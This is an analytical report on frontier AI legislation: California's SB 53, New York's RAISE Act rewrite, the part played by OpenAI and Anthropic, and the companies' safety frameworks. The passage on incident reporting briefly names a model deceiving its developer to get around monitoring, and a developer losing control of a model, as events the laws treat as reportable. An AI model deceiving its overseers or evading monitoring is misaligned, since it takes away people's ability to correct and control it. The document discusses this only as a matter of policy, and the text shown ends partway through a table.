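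On that reading, California might have gained from the exchange, because the Code requires more risk management than SB 53 does. A developer that actually followed the Code would probably manage its risks better than one that did only the minimum under SB 53. The state would also have avoided hiring scarce specialists to check work that European officials were already checking.

This is a good argument for recognizing companies that comply with the Code. It does not support accepting a signature alone, which is what Lehane requested, or accepting the CAISI route, because a voluntary testing agreement imposes no comparable duties. Even if California required compliance with the Code, it would still rely on the Commission to notice and pursue violations. A safer design would compare the two regimes duty by duty and let the state penalize a company that failed to meet the substitute standard.

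### The recognition clause that California enacted

SB 53 follows something like that design, but for a single duty. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has no clause accepting the EU Code, and no signature or agreement satisfies the act as a whole. It does let a federal standard stand in for California's rules on reporting critical safety incidents, on these conditions:

- The Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document, but it does not have to.
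- The federal text must contain incident-reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. It need not require reports to California itself.
- Its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
- A developer must declare to the Office that it will use the federal standard. It then counts as compliant only to the extent that it meets that standard, and falling short violates California's act.
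- The Office must revoke the designation if the federal text no longer meets the conditions.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls this a "potential safe harbor". The clause has no effect until the Office designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The EU Code cannot qualify because it is not federal. An agreement between CAISI and one company does not appear to be a law, regulation or guidance document either, although CAISI could in principle publish guidance that would qualify.

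Another clause may give federal agreements a small role. If SB 53 "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body, the contract prevails. If a CAISI agreement counted as such a contract and prohibited a company from disclosing a test result, the company could probably withhold that result in California, but its other duties would remain.

The recognition clause probably entered the bill in early September, less than four weeks after OpenAI's letter. The California Legislature's (2025) summary of the 2 September version does not mention incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services, but its summary of the 5 September version does. The timing is only weak evidence that the letter had any effect. Committee staff listed a dozen or so changes made "to address opposition concerns", and the recognition clause is not among them. They explained it instead as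 a possible basis for a national reporting standard.

Newsom's own explanation also concerned federal law. Newsom (2025) told the state Senate in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* that the bill authorized "a compliance pathway for critical incident-reporting requirements" and so helped businesses avoid duplicate or conflicting rules. Lehane had also used the phrase "compliance pathway", but it is ordinary regulatory language and shows little by itself. Newsom encouraged legislators to align with any later federal standards, provided they kept "the high bar established by SB 53". He did not mention the EU Code.

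OpenAI had not endorsed SB 53, but after Newsom signed it, the company welcomed what it called "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Fortune, 2025), with the caveat "if implemented correctly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI later proposed that Congress write SB 53 and other state laws into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

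## Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and the changes to the bill

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, the first major tech company to do so, as Perlo (2025) reported for NBC News. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked California to accept the EU Code in place of its own rules. Legislators had finished changing the bill by the time Anthropic endorsed it. They had dropped the independent audits, narrowed the whistleblower protections and cut back the list of incidents that companies must report, so Anthropic endorsed a lighter bill than the one OpenAI had lobbied against in August.

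### Anthropic's reasons and its three reservations

Anthropic's first argument was that the bill would "formalize practices" already common among frontier developers. The company cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy and system cards, along with similar approaches at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft.

Anthropic also warned that, without a law, competition would increasingly tempt companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. A company that publishes worrying test results takes a risk that a competitor can avoid by staying silent, so each has a reason to publish less. A law that makes every company publish removes the advantage of staying silent.

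This works better for disclosure than for safety. Anthropic added that all covered models would now be "legally held to this standard", but under SB 53 each company sets its own standard and can later lower it, so a lab that openly weakened its safeguards could still comply.

Anthropic also named three areas where it wanted the rules to go further:

- **Coverage.** It called the threshold of 10^26 operations an "acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall below it.
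- **Detail.** Developers should have to disclose more about their tests, evaluations and safeguards.
- **Updating.** Regulators should be able to revise the rules as the technology changes.

In all three areas, the July version of the bill went further than the one Anthropic endorsed. It also covered a large developer's smaller models, unless the developer explained why they posed no material catastrophic risk. It required safety protocols written "in specific detail". It also let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation, but not developers' duties.

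Anthropic did not ask legislators to restore any of this. Its letter of support, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed it, omits the three reservations and says only that no major piece of legislation is perfect. The session was ending that week, which left little time for further amendments. Still, Anthropic published its wish for a stronger law on its website but left it out of the letter legislators had.

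### From the July text to the September text

The Assembly's privacy committee made the bill stricter before its requirements were eased. At a hearing on 16 July, the committee added yearly third-party audits despite objections from the tech industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). It also took a new revenue threshold of $100 million from Anthropic. Committee staff wrote that Anthropic had "recently referenced" that figure in its transparency proposal, published nine days before the hearing.

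According to LegiScan's record of the bill, the July amendments went into the text on 17 July. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill until 29 August, then passed it with changes that went into the text on 2 September. The Assembly amended it once more on Friday 5 September. Anthropic endorsed the bill on Monday 8 September, and the text did not change again before Newsom signed it. Every change in the table below therefore came before the endorsement.

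The last column lists what the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies requested in a July letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted at length. They wrote the letter before the committee added audits and set the fines.

| Subject | Text of 17 July | Text of 5 September | The Chamber coalition's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | None in this letter |
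| Fines | Maximum of $10,000 to $10 million, depending on intent and danger | Up to $1 million, depending on severity | 60 days to fix a violation first |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, unpaid advisers, board members | Only employees who work on critical safety risks | Don't call contractors "employees"; use a separate term for both |
| Report on each new model | Results, and the reasoning behind them | Summaries; a system card is enough | Accept model cards with high-level summaries |
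| Risks from internal use | Assessments published online | Confidential summaries sent to the state | Allow more redactions |
| Who can update the definitions | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on a state department's advice | No "unfettered" power for the attorney general |
| Cyberattacks that count as catastrophic | The model carries out or assists the attack | The model acts without meaningful human oversight | Leave out capabilities that existing software already has |
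| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million, with lighter duties below it | Judge models by risk, not developers by size |

Between the July and September texts, the maximum fine fell for repeated serious violations and rose for minor ones. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the final version cut fines for "catastrophic" incidents from $10 million to $1 million. In the July text, however, the $10 million maximum applied only to a company that had knowingly created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and had done so before. The maximum for a first such violation was already $1 million. A company that unknowingly published a document late would have had 30 days to correct the mistake under the July text, and would have owed at most $10,000 if it didn't. The September text has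 no grace period and sets a single $1 million maximum, although the amount must reflect the severity of the violation.

The same article lists permission to redact trade secrets among the ways the bill was weakened. The July text already allowed that.

Removing the audit requirement mattered more, even though no audits would have taken place before 2030. The auditor would have checked whether a company had followed its safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge compliance. The second check would have exposed vague protocols, which are hard to violate. The committee's staff had argued in July that the public should not rely on developers to assess themselves, just as a teacher should not let students grade their own exams.

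The final text narrowed whistleblower protections more than the Chamber coalition had asked. The coalition objected to classing contractors as employees but suggested a new term, "covered person", that would include both. Legislators removed contractors altogether. Committee staff noted that this leaves auditors and red-teamers, the outside testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses, without protection under the act. Anthropic had asked for the same exclusion in SB 1047 a year earlier, but there is no public evidence that it asked again for SB 53.

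The cyberattack change received less attention. Under the July text, a model that helped human hackers cause $1 billion in damage would have created a catastrophic risk. The final text covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a developer can leave assistance to human hackers out of its framework and still comply with the act.

The final text follows a request most closely in the report on new models. The coalition wanted companies to be able to rely on model cards, with a high-level summary of their evaluations and of any third-party involvement, and the September text provides almost exactly that. This is fairly good evidence that the coalition had influence, but others may have asked for the same thing. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, said that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy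 groups, safety experts and academics, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Wiener said on 17 September that he could not recall many of the details.

Anthropic may well have been one of those tech companies. The dates rule out legislators having weakened the bill in response to Anthropic's public endorsement, but they don't show what the company asked for in private.

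### Which incidents a company must report

San Francisco Public Press reported that the late amendments turned SB 53 from an early warning system into "an exercise in post-disaster documentation". It said companies have to report an incident only after it has hurt someone or destroyed property, unless the incident poses a "catastrophic risk".

| Event | Text of 17 July | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
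| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody has been hurt yet | Report | No report |
| A model crosses the developer's own danger threshold for the first time | Report | No report |
| A developer loses control of a model, which destroys $5 million of property but injures nobody | Report | No report |
| Outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring | Report | Report only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
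| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Report | Report |

SB 53 now requires developers to report stolen weights and loss of control only if they lead to death or injury. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophe, and they must report deceptive behavior by a model even if no harm has occurred.

That exception is narrower than the newspaper's wording suggests. It covers only deception by the model, so a theft of weights does not qualify even if it plainly raises the risk of a catastrophe. The developer also has to decide whether the deception shows a materially higher risk, so a company that is less worried about its own model will report less.

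The 24-hour rule doesn't fill the gap. It applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the event must first meet the definition of such an incident. Committee staff gave the example of a developer that discovers its model helped develop a bioweapon. Read literally, the final text would not require an alert until the weapon had harmed someone, unless the model had also deceived the developer. The developer would probably call the police anyway.

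"Post-disaster documentation" is too harsh a description of the act as a whole. Besides the risk summaries they publish with each new model, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries sent to the Office may well contain warnings, but developers submit them on a schedule, whereas the July text would have required a report within 15 days of a theft.

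None of the coalition's published requests explains this change. In its July letter, the coalition asked for the removal of "vague triggers" and for more flexible deadlines, but not for a rule that stolen weights count only after an injury.

### What the opponents wanted

The Chamber coalition, which included the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, thanked legislators in September for "meaningful improvements" and still opposed the bill unless they amended it further. It wanted them to:

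- state that a developer is not responsible for a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially modified;
- let companies withhold confidential information without having to justify each redaction;
- drop the special whistleblower rules and rely on existing law;
- give companies at least 60 days to fix a violation, and more flexibility on incident reports while they are still investigating.

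The point about modified models was reasonable, particularly for companies that let anyone download their models. In July the coalition had also made a good case against publishing security measures in detail, comparing it to a bank posting a plan of its cameras online, and the September text required less detail.

The other complaints were weaker. A developer that doesn't have all the facts after 15 days can file a report and amend it later. Existing whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, and Newsom's expert group had pointed out that a company can endanger the public and break its own safety policy without breaking any law.

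In one heading of their July letter, the trade groups urged legislators to take "competing viewpoints in industry" seriously "to avoid granting competitive advantages". They didn't say which companies would gain, but the letter shows that their members disagreed about the bill and that some saw it as a possible advantage for their competitors.

Chamber of Progress, another tech industry group, opposed the bill outright. It called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and the paperwork impractical, and wanted a threshold based on what a model can do and how people use it. Part of its letter attacked a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which had been in SB 1047 but was not in SB 53. The Senate's floor analysis of 12 September reprinted the letter a week after the final amendments, so senators read objections to an earlier version of the bill.

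The Consumer Technology Association, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Los Angeles County Business Federation and a software industry association also registered opposition. The legislative analyses list these groups without giving their reasons.

Investors' role is harder to trace because no venture capital firm appears among the registered opponents. San Francisco Public Press reports that the people who had lobbied to weaken SB 53 later set up Leading the Future, a super PAC whose funders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. This connects investors to the campaign in general but doesn't show which provisions of SB 53 they wanted to change.

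### Anthropic's lobbying

San Francisco Public Press reports that Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53, but does not give the period or say whether the money also covered lobbying on other California bills. The article calls SB 53 the law Anthropic "ended up endorsing", which suggests that at least some of the spending came before September, while the text was still changing.

The sum is small next to what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in 2025, which was $920,000 in the second quarter and $1 million in the third, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter. These totals cover every federal issue a company lobbied on, so they give only a sense of scale, but they make it unlikely that Anthropic outspent the bill's opponents.

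### Whether the endorsement helped, and what it cost

On a favorable reading, Anthropic helped pass a law that most of the industry was resisting. The timing supports this reading, since the endorsement came three days before the bill's last committee hearing. The endorsement also undercut any claim that the bill was unworkable for frontier developers.

The votes suggest that SB 53 would have passed the Legislature without Anthropic's endorsement. The privacy committee had approved the tougher July version 10–0. The Assembly passed the final version 59–7 on 12 September, 18 votes more than it needed, and the Senate agreed 29–8 the next day. If the endorsement made a difference, it more likely affected the decision of Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 after Anthropic gave that bill only hesitant approval. Anthropic, a leading California developer, supported SB 53 without conditions. But SB 53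 also drew on the report of Newsom's own expert group, which gave him a reason to sign it regardless of Anthropic's position.

A less flattering reading is that Anthropic supported a law that placed little burden on it. The best evidence is its own statement, because a law that formalizes what a company already does should be easy for that company to obey. The largest fine, $1 million, is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer that could face it. KQED's headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, makes a similar judgment, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* calls SB 53 "watered-down". Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53's "measure of legislative restraint", according to *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*.

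The tougher July text was before the Assembly for almost seven weeks, and Anthropic did not publicly endorse it. The company may have been holding out for a less demanding bill, or it may just have been waiting for the final wording, as a careful company would. In its published reservations, Anthropic favored a stronger law but did not mention audits, contractors or stolen weights, so they don't show which explanation is right.

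The second reading is better supported, but the two are compatible. A law can require little of Anthropic and still bind a competitor that publishes less. The law also limits Anthropic. The company could previously have abandoned its safety policy without explanation, but now it must publish and justify any material change. The endorsement shows that one developer was willing to accept that limit when the main trade groups were not. It doesn't show that Anthropic would have accepted the audits and early theft reports that legislators had just removed from the bill.

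## New York's rewrite of the RAISE Act to match SB 53

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on 12 June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. The New York bill was stricter in several ways, including a ban on releasing unsafe models. But Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it, and by then SB 53 had become law. In December she proposed replacing the entire bill with SB 53's text.

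### The bill that legislators passed

Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores gave the largest AI companies an early draft around autumn 2024 and a second that December, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. He said some groups commented in detail, while venture capital groups in California chose not to and later spent money trying to defeat the bill.

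Both houses passed version S6953-B of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). It applied to any company that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. Before deploying a model, the company had to publish a safety protocol, put safeguards in place and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It had to report any safety incident within 72 hours, and it could not deploy a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes.

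Under this ban, the attorney general could have challenged a release, and asked a court for an injunction to stop it, even if the company's own tests had found no such risk. Transformer described the ban as applying when a company's tests found such a risk, but the text has no such condition. "Deploy" also included a company's own use of a model, except for training, testing and legal compliance, so the ban could have applied before the company sold the model to anyone. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society pointed out that much would have depended on how the attorney general read the word "reasonable".

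The passed bill did not require audits, although several accounts say it did. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, reports that the 2026 amendment removed them, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists them among the duties in the act that Hochul signed. The first version of the bill, S6953, which the New York State Senate published in March 2025, required a yearly independent audit and a public report on it. S6953-B, the version Hochul signed, has no such requirement. Legislators therefore dropped the audits between March and June 2025, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) correctly says. Cooley probably compared the final law with the March version instead of the one Hochul signed, because its description of the original act also includes a $5 million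 test for large developers that appears only in the March version.

SB 53 can't explain why the RAISE Act lost its audit requirement, because California's bill had no such requirement until July, a month after New York's was removed.

Legislators removed the whistleblower section in the same period. According to MultiState, Bores's office believed New York labor law already covered most or all of the conduct the section addressed.

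### How chapter amendments work

New York legislators customarily hold a passed bill until the governor requests it, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Once the bill arrives, the governor has 10 days to act, not counting Sundays, or 30 if the legislature is out of session. She can delay requesting a controversial bill until late December. Governor Hochul did this in 2023 with a ban on non-compete agreements, which she vetoed six months after it passed.

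Hochul can also offer to sign a bill in exchange for a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that makes the agreed changes the next year. No law or rule requires legislators to pass it, but MultiState writes that no legislature has dared to back out. Hochul has used the method more than any of her predecessors, on about one in seven of the bills sent to her.

This puts the sponsors in a weak position. Although the legislature has passed their bill, the governor can veto it if they reject her terms. She can also wait until there is little time left to bargain.

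### From Hochul's substitute to the final law

The legislature delivered the RAISE Act to Hochul on 9 December 2025, and she sent back a marked-up copy the same day. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, in Transformer, cited two unnamed people who had read the markup and reported that Hochul had struck out the whole bill and replaced it with SB 53, almost word for word. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* gave the same account, also citing people who had reviewed the markup. Hochul's spokesperson would not discuss the details.

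One of Lapowsky's sources summed up Governor Hochul's position as "Take it or leave it." Her office eventually made some concessions, and she signed the bill on 19 December. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that legislative leaders won back the 72-hour deadline and several smaller points.

Hochul signed the June text, without the agreed changes. In her approval message, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes, she wrote that she was signing "on the basis of this agreement" to change it. The sponsors' announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), cited S6953-B by number but described the agreed changes as if they were already in it. For instance, it said that the law "increases fines to $3 million dollars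 for repeat violations", although the signed text allowed $30 million.

Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026. The Senate passed it on 28 January and the Assembly on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after Hochul signed it, and Gounardes's spokesman had told San Francisco Public Press that legislators would not be doing their jobs if they missed that date. The amendment did not reach Hochul until 20 March. On these dates, the original act, including its release ban, was in force for eight days, which gave the attorney general little chance to use it.

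The New York State Senate's amendment, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original provisions with new ones that take effect on 1 January 2027. In the table below, the column for Hochul's proposal is based on press accounts from people who had read it, and the other columns are based on the legal texts.

| | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Final law, March 2026 | SB 53 |
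|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Most duties on frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same revenue test, with lighter duties on smaller frontier developers | Same as New York's final law |
| Ban on releasing unsafe models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
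| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Distilled models | Count as frontier models if computing cost over $5 million | No special rule | No special rule | No special rule |
| Audits | None | None reported | None | None |
| Enforcing office | Attorney general, who receives reports along with the state's homeland security division | Attorney general; receiving office not reported | Attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and writes rules | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services receives reports |

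### What the rewrite changed

The 72-hour deadline was the sponsors' most visible success, but it now applies to far fewer events. The final law uses SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which California's legislators had narrowed in early September. For example, the June bill would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours if the theft was "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The final law requires a report only if somebody dies or is injured as a result of the theft.

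The original duty to report thefts would not have covered a theft that plainly raised no risk, so San Francisco Public Press overstated it by calling it unconditional. But the newspaper was right that the negotiations with Hochul reopened a loophole in California's approach. Gounardes's office told the newspaper that it had written the theft provision to close that loophole. Besides faster reporting, New York kept one other advantage over California. Its reporting period starts once a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so the company can't wait until it is certain.

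Because of the revenue test, well-funded companies with little revenue now have only the lighter duties. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, led by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, which is thought to train large models but has no revenue.

The loss of the rule on distilled models probably matters less than its defenders claimed. Distillation means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one to give it similar abilities. The sponsors wanted to cover developers such as China's DeepSeek, which reportedly works this way, and one of Lapowsky's sources said that the governor's office had "let China off the hook". But the June bill's duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. A developer that had only distilled a single model for $6 million would have been exempt even with the rule, and DeepSeek would have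 been covered only if its total spending exceeded $100 million.

Hochul's text also added SB 53 duties missing from the June bill, including reports on new models and on risks from internal use. Smaller frontier developers now have some obligations. The law covers risks to more than 50 people, while the June bill required at least 100 casualties. These changes make the final law broader than the June bill in places, but the companies already had to do all of this in California.

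Legislators also obtained several things that SB 53 lacks:

- The new office can write regulations, including further reporting and publication requirements. Large developers pay its running costs.
- Large developers must file a statement every two years that names their main owners, or face a fine of $1,000 a day.
- Safety frameworks must describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each subject. According to City & State, California's law asks how it "approaches" them.
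- A developer that follows a federal reporting standard instead of New York's must send the state copies of its federal reports.

Unlike California's SB 53, New York's final law has no section protecting employees who report catastrophic risks.

The June bill let New York's attorney general seek an injunction as well as a fine, but the penalty section of the final law mentions only fines. This change would have made it harder for the state to stop a release before any harm occurred, even if the rewrite had kept the release ban.

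### Who asked for what

Most of the groups that campaigned against the RAISE Act wanted New York to have no such law, so they were not asking for it to match SB 53. Eight organizations, including Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, and one policy expert opposed the bill in a joint letter (R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*). They preferred industry best practices, support for safety research and enforcement of existing laws against misuse.

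The AI Alliance represents open-source developers and academics, among others. Two days before the bill passed, the AI Alliance (2025) argued in a letter to legislative leaders that the bill would undermine New York's position as a center of AI innovation. The group later claimed on its campaign page that the act would be "far more onerous than any established framework globally". This is doubtful because the EU already required developers to assess a wider range of risks. The group also paid for advertisements, which reached more than two million people according to *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, an article in The Verge.

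The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more. Transformer found that the group had lobbying contracts worth over $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising between June and early October 2025. Some of its Facebook advertisements gave people a form letter to send to the governor. The group warned that overregulation could destroy thousands of technology jobs in New York.

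Leading the Future, the super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began advertising against Bores's campaign for Congress the week Hochul sent back her markup. The advertisement said the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Copying California's law would address that complaint, but so would vetoing the bill or passing a federal law that overrode it.

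There is less evidence that companies asked for the RAISE Act to match SB 53. Axios reported that "AI companies and startups" had been urging major changes and suggesting that the bill "more closely mirror SB 53", but it did not name any of them. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, but this does not show what the two companies wanted from the bill.

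Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC, the city's technology trade group, had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's in talks with legislators, and that Hochul's proposal went further than the group had asked. Tech:NYC declined to comment. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) called alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". If the sources are right, Hochul was not simply adopting the local industry's requests, although other companies may have asked for more.

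OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the rewritten act. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews's article for the privacy association IAPP, reports that both firms told The New York Times that similar laws in two large states were good for AI policy. OpenAI's Chris Lehane still preferred a federal standard but called the combination of the two states "a big step in the right direction". Four months earlier, he had asked California to accept other regimes in place of its own rules.

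The governor is on record requesting the rewrite, but what companies told her office in private is unknown. The two companies' later support for the rewrite does not show that either requested it. Brockman's donations are not good evidence of OpenAI's position, because the reports name him, not the company, as the donor.

### The governor's motives

Hochul raised money from people on both sides of the dispute. On 3 October, while his bill awaited her decision, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000 for her re-election campaign. She also traveled to San Francisco to raise money with help from Ron Conway, an investor and major backer of Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC. San Francisco Public Press described both events, citing The New York Times.

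Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, denied any connection. "Campaign donations have no impact on government decisions," she told Lapowsky, adding that the governor judged every bill on its merits. A person who had read the markup guessed at another explanation, saying, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Gounardes said that he and Bores felt heavy pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiations. But that pressure was on the sponsors, who wanted a stronger law, so it doesn't explain why the governor wanted a weaker one.

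Hochul's stated reason for the rewrite was that the two states would form a "unified benchmark" while the federal government lagged behind. This is a plausible motive for copying SB 53, because two large states with the same law would be harder to accuse of creating a patchwork. President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws about a week before, and some people had already suggested SB 53 as a model for a national standard. Uniformity is a weaker reason for rejecting the release ban, because a company could have complied with both New York's stricter rule and California's law.

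### Whether California's minimum became New York's maximum

One of Lapowsky's sources said that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and that Hochul's proposal would make it "the ceiling". But after the final deal, Bores told City & State that the sponsors had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes called the resulting law the strongest in the country.

Bores is right that New York's final law exceeds SB 53 in some ways. A company can owe three times as much for a second violation, has 12 fewer days to report an incident, and faces stricter rules on who supervises it. The source's complaint fits the larger changes better. The June bill would have let the state block a release, which was its main limit on what companies could release, and it covered companies based on what they spent on training. Both provisions disappeared when the governor substituted the text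 of SB 53, which has neither. The June bill also required companies to report several kinds of dangerous event, including stolen weights, before anyone was hurt. SB 53 and New York's final law require such an early report only when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

San Francisco Public Press estimated, without explaining its method, that the provisions New York took from SB 53 are about 95% identical to the original. The estimate does not cover parts of New York's law that have no counterpart in California, such as the ownership statements. The newspaper also called the two laws nearly indistinguishable in their effect. This is fair for the contents of a safety framework but not for New York's deadline or its rulemaking office.

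An existing law can also make a new one more likely to pass. In October 2025, people following the bill told Transformer that a veto was unlikely, especially since California had acted. MultiState later reported that Hochul had threatened to veto the bill unless its text was replaced with SB 53's. Without a California law to copy, she might have accepted more of the RAISE Act, or she might have vetoed it as Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The public record doesn't show which she would have done. If she would have vetoed it, copying SB 53 gave New York a law it would not otherwise have had, and gave a second attorney general the power to penalize a developer for breaking its own framework.

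The new office could widen the gap between the two states' rules. It can require companies to publish or report more without new legislation, whereas California's agencies have no similar power under SB 53, according to Cooley. Each year from 2028, it must also recommend any changes to the law. The office could ask for early warnings about stolen model weights, a provision the sponsors lost in the rewrite, but it would probably need a new statute to ban the release of a dangerous model.

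## What SB 53 asked of firms that already published safety policies

The publishing requirements in SB 53, which New York copied, mostly match what large developers already did. But the law also requires reports that companies previously had no way of filing, and it lets the attorney general penalize a company for breaking promises that used to be voluntary. SB 53 still has a reputation for asking large developers to do what they already did, and Anthropic described it that way when it endorsed the bill. CSIS, which looked at bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding ones had failed and that the ones that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice.

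### What the existing frameworks promised

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect. They are among the twelve companies whose frameworks appear in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organization that tests frontier models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve frameworks on what they commit the companies to do.

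The researchers, from the group SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it never mentioned and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

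No company scored above 34%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues think low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, well above any company's actual score. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many reserved discretion over major decisions such as whether to pause development.

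The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies twice a year using a panel of outside experts. Its grades for safety frameworks in the *AI Safety Index* (2025) and *AI Safety Index* (2026) allow a rough comparison between just before SB 53 took effect and about five months after.

| Company | Main framework in late 2025 | Stelling and colleagues' score | Institute's grade, December 2025 | Institute's grade, July 2026 |
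|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | 20% | C+ | C |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | 21% | D+ | C- |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 16% | D+ | D |

Some grades rose and others fell, and changes this small may reflect the panel's judgment as much as the companies' work. But the Future of Life Institute reported that all five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. If the deadlines prompted those updates, the companies had not already been doing everything the laws required.

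These scores don't show whether a company complies with a law. Stelling and colleagues judged only the text of the frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The researchers also gave credit for having a capability threshold without checking whether it was low enough to catch a dangerous model.

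The researchers noted that their criteria resemble parts of the EU Code but left mapping the two to future work. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the five companies' frameworks with individual measures in the Code, such as the duty to base release decisions on whether systemic risks are acceptable. That comparison helps readers find gaps, but a matching passage in a policy doesn't prove that the company follows it.

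SB 53 is also much less demanding than either the Code or the SaferAI criteria. The law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, so a framework that scored 16% might well comply.

### SB 53's duties one by one

A comparison with earlier practice also has to cover the act's other duties, including those that apply when a developer revises its framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks and whatever each company published to explain its changes. The table combines that record with the scorecards and the companies' own documents.

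| Duty under SB 53 | Before 2026 | What the five companies were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Already done | All five had one |
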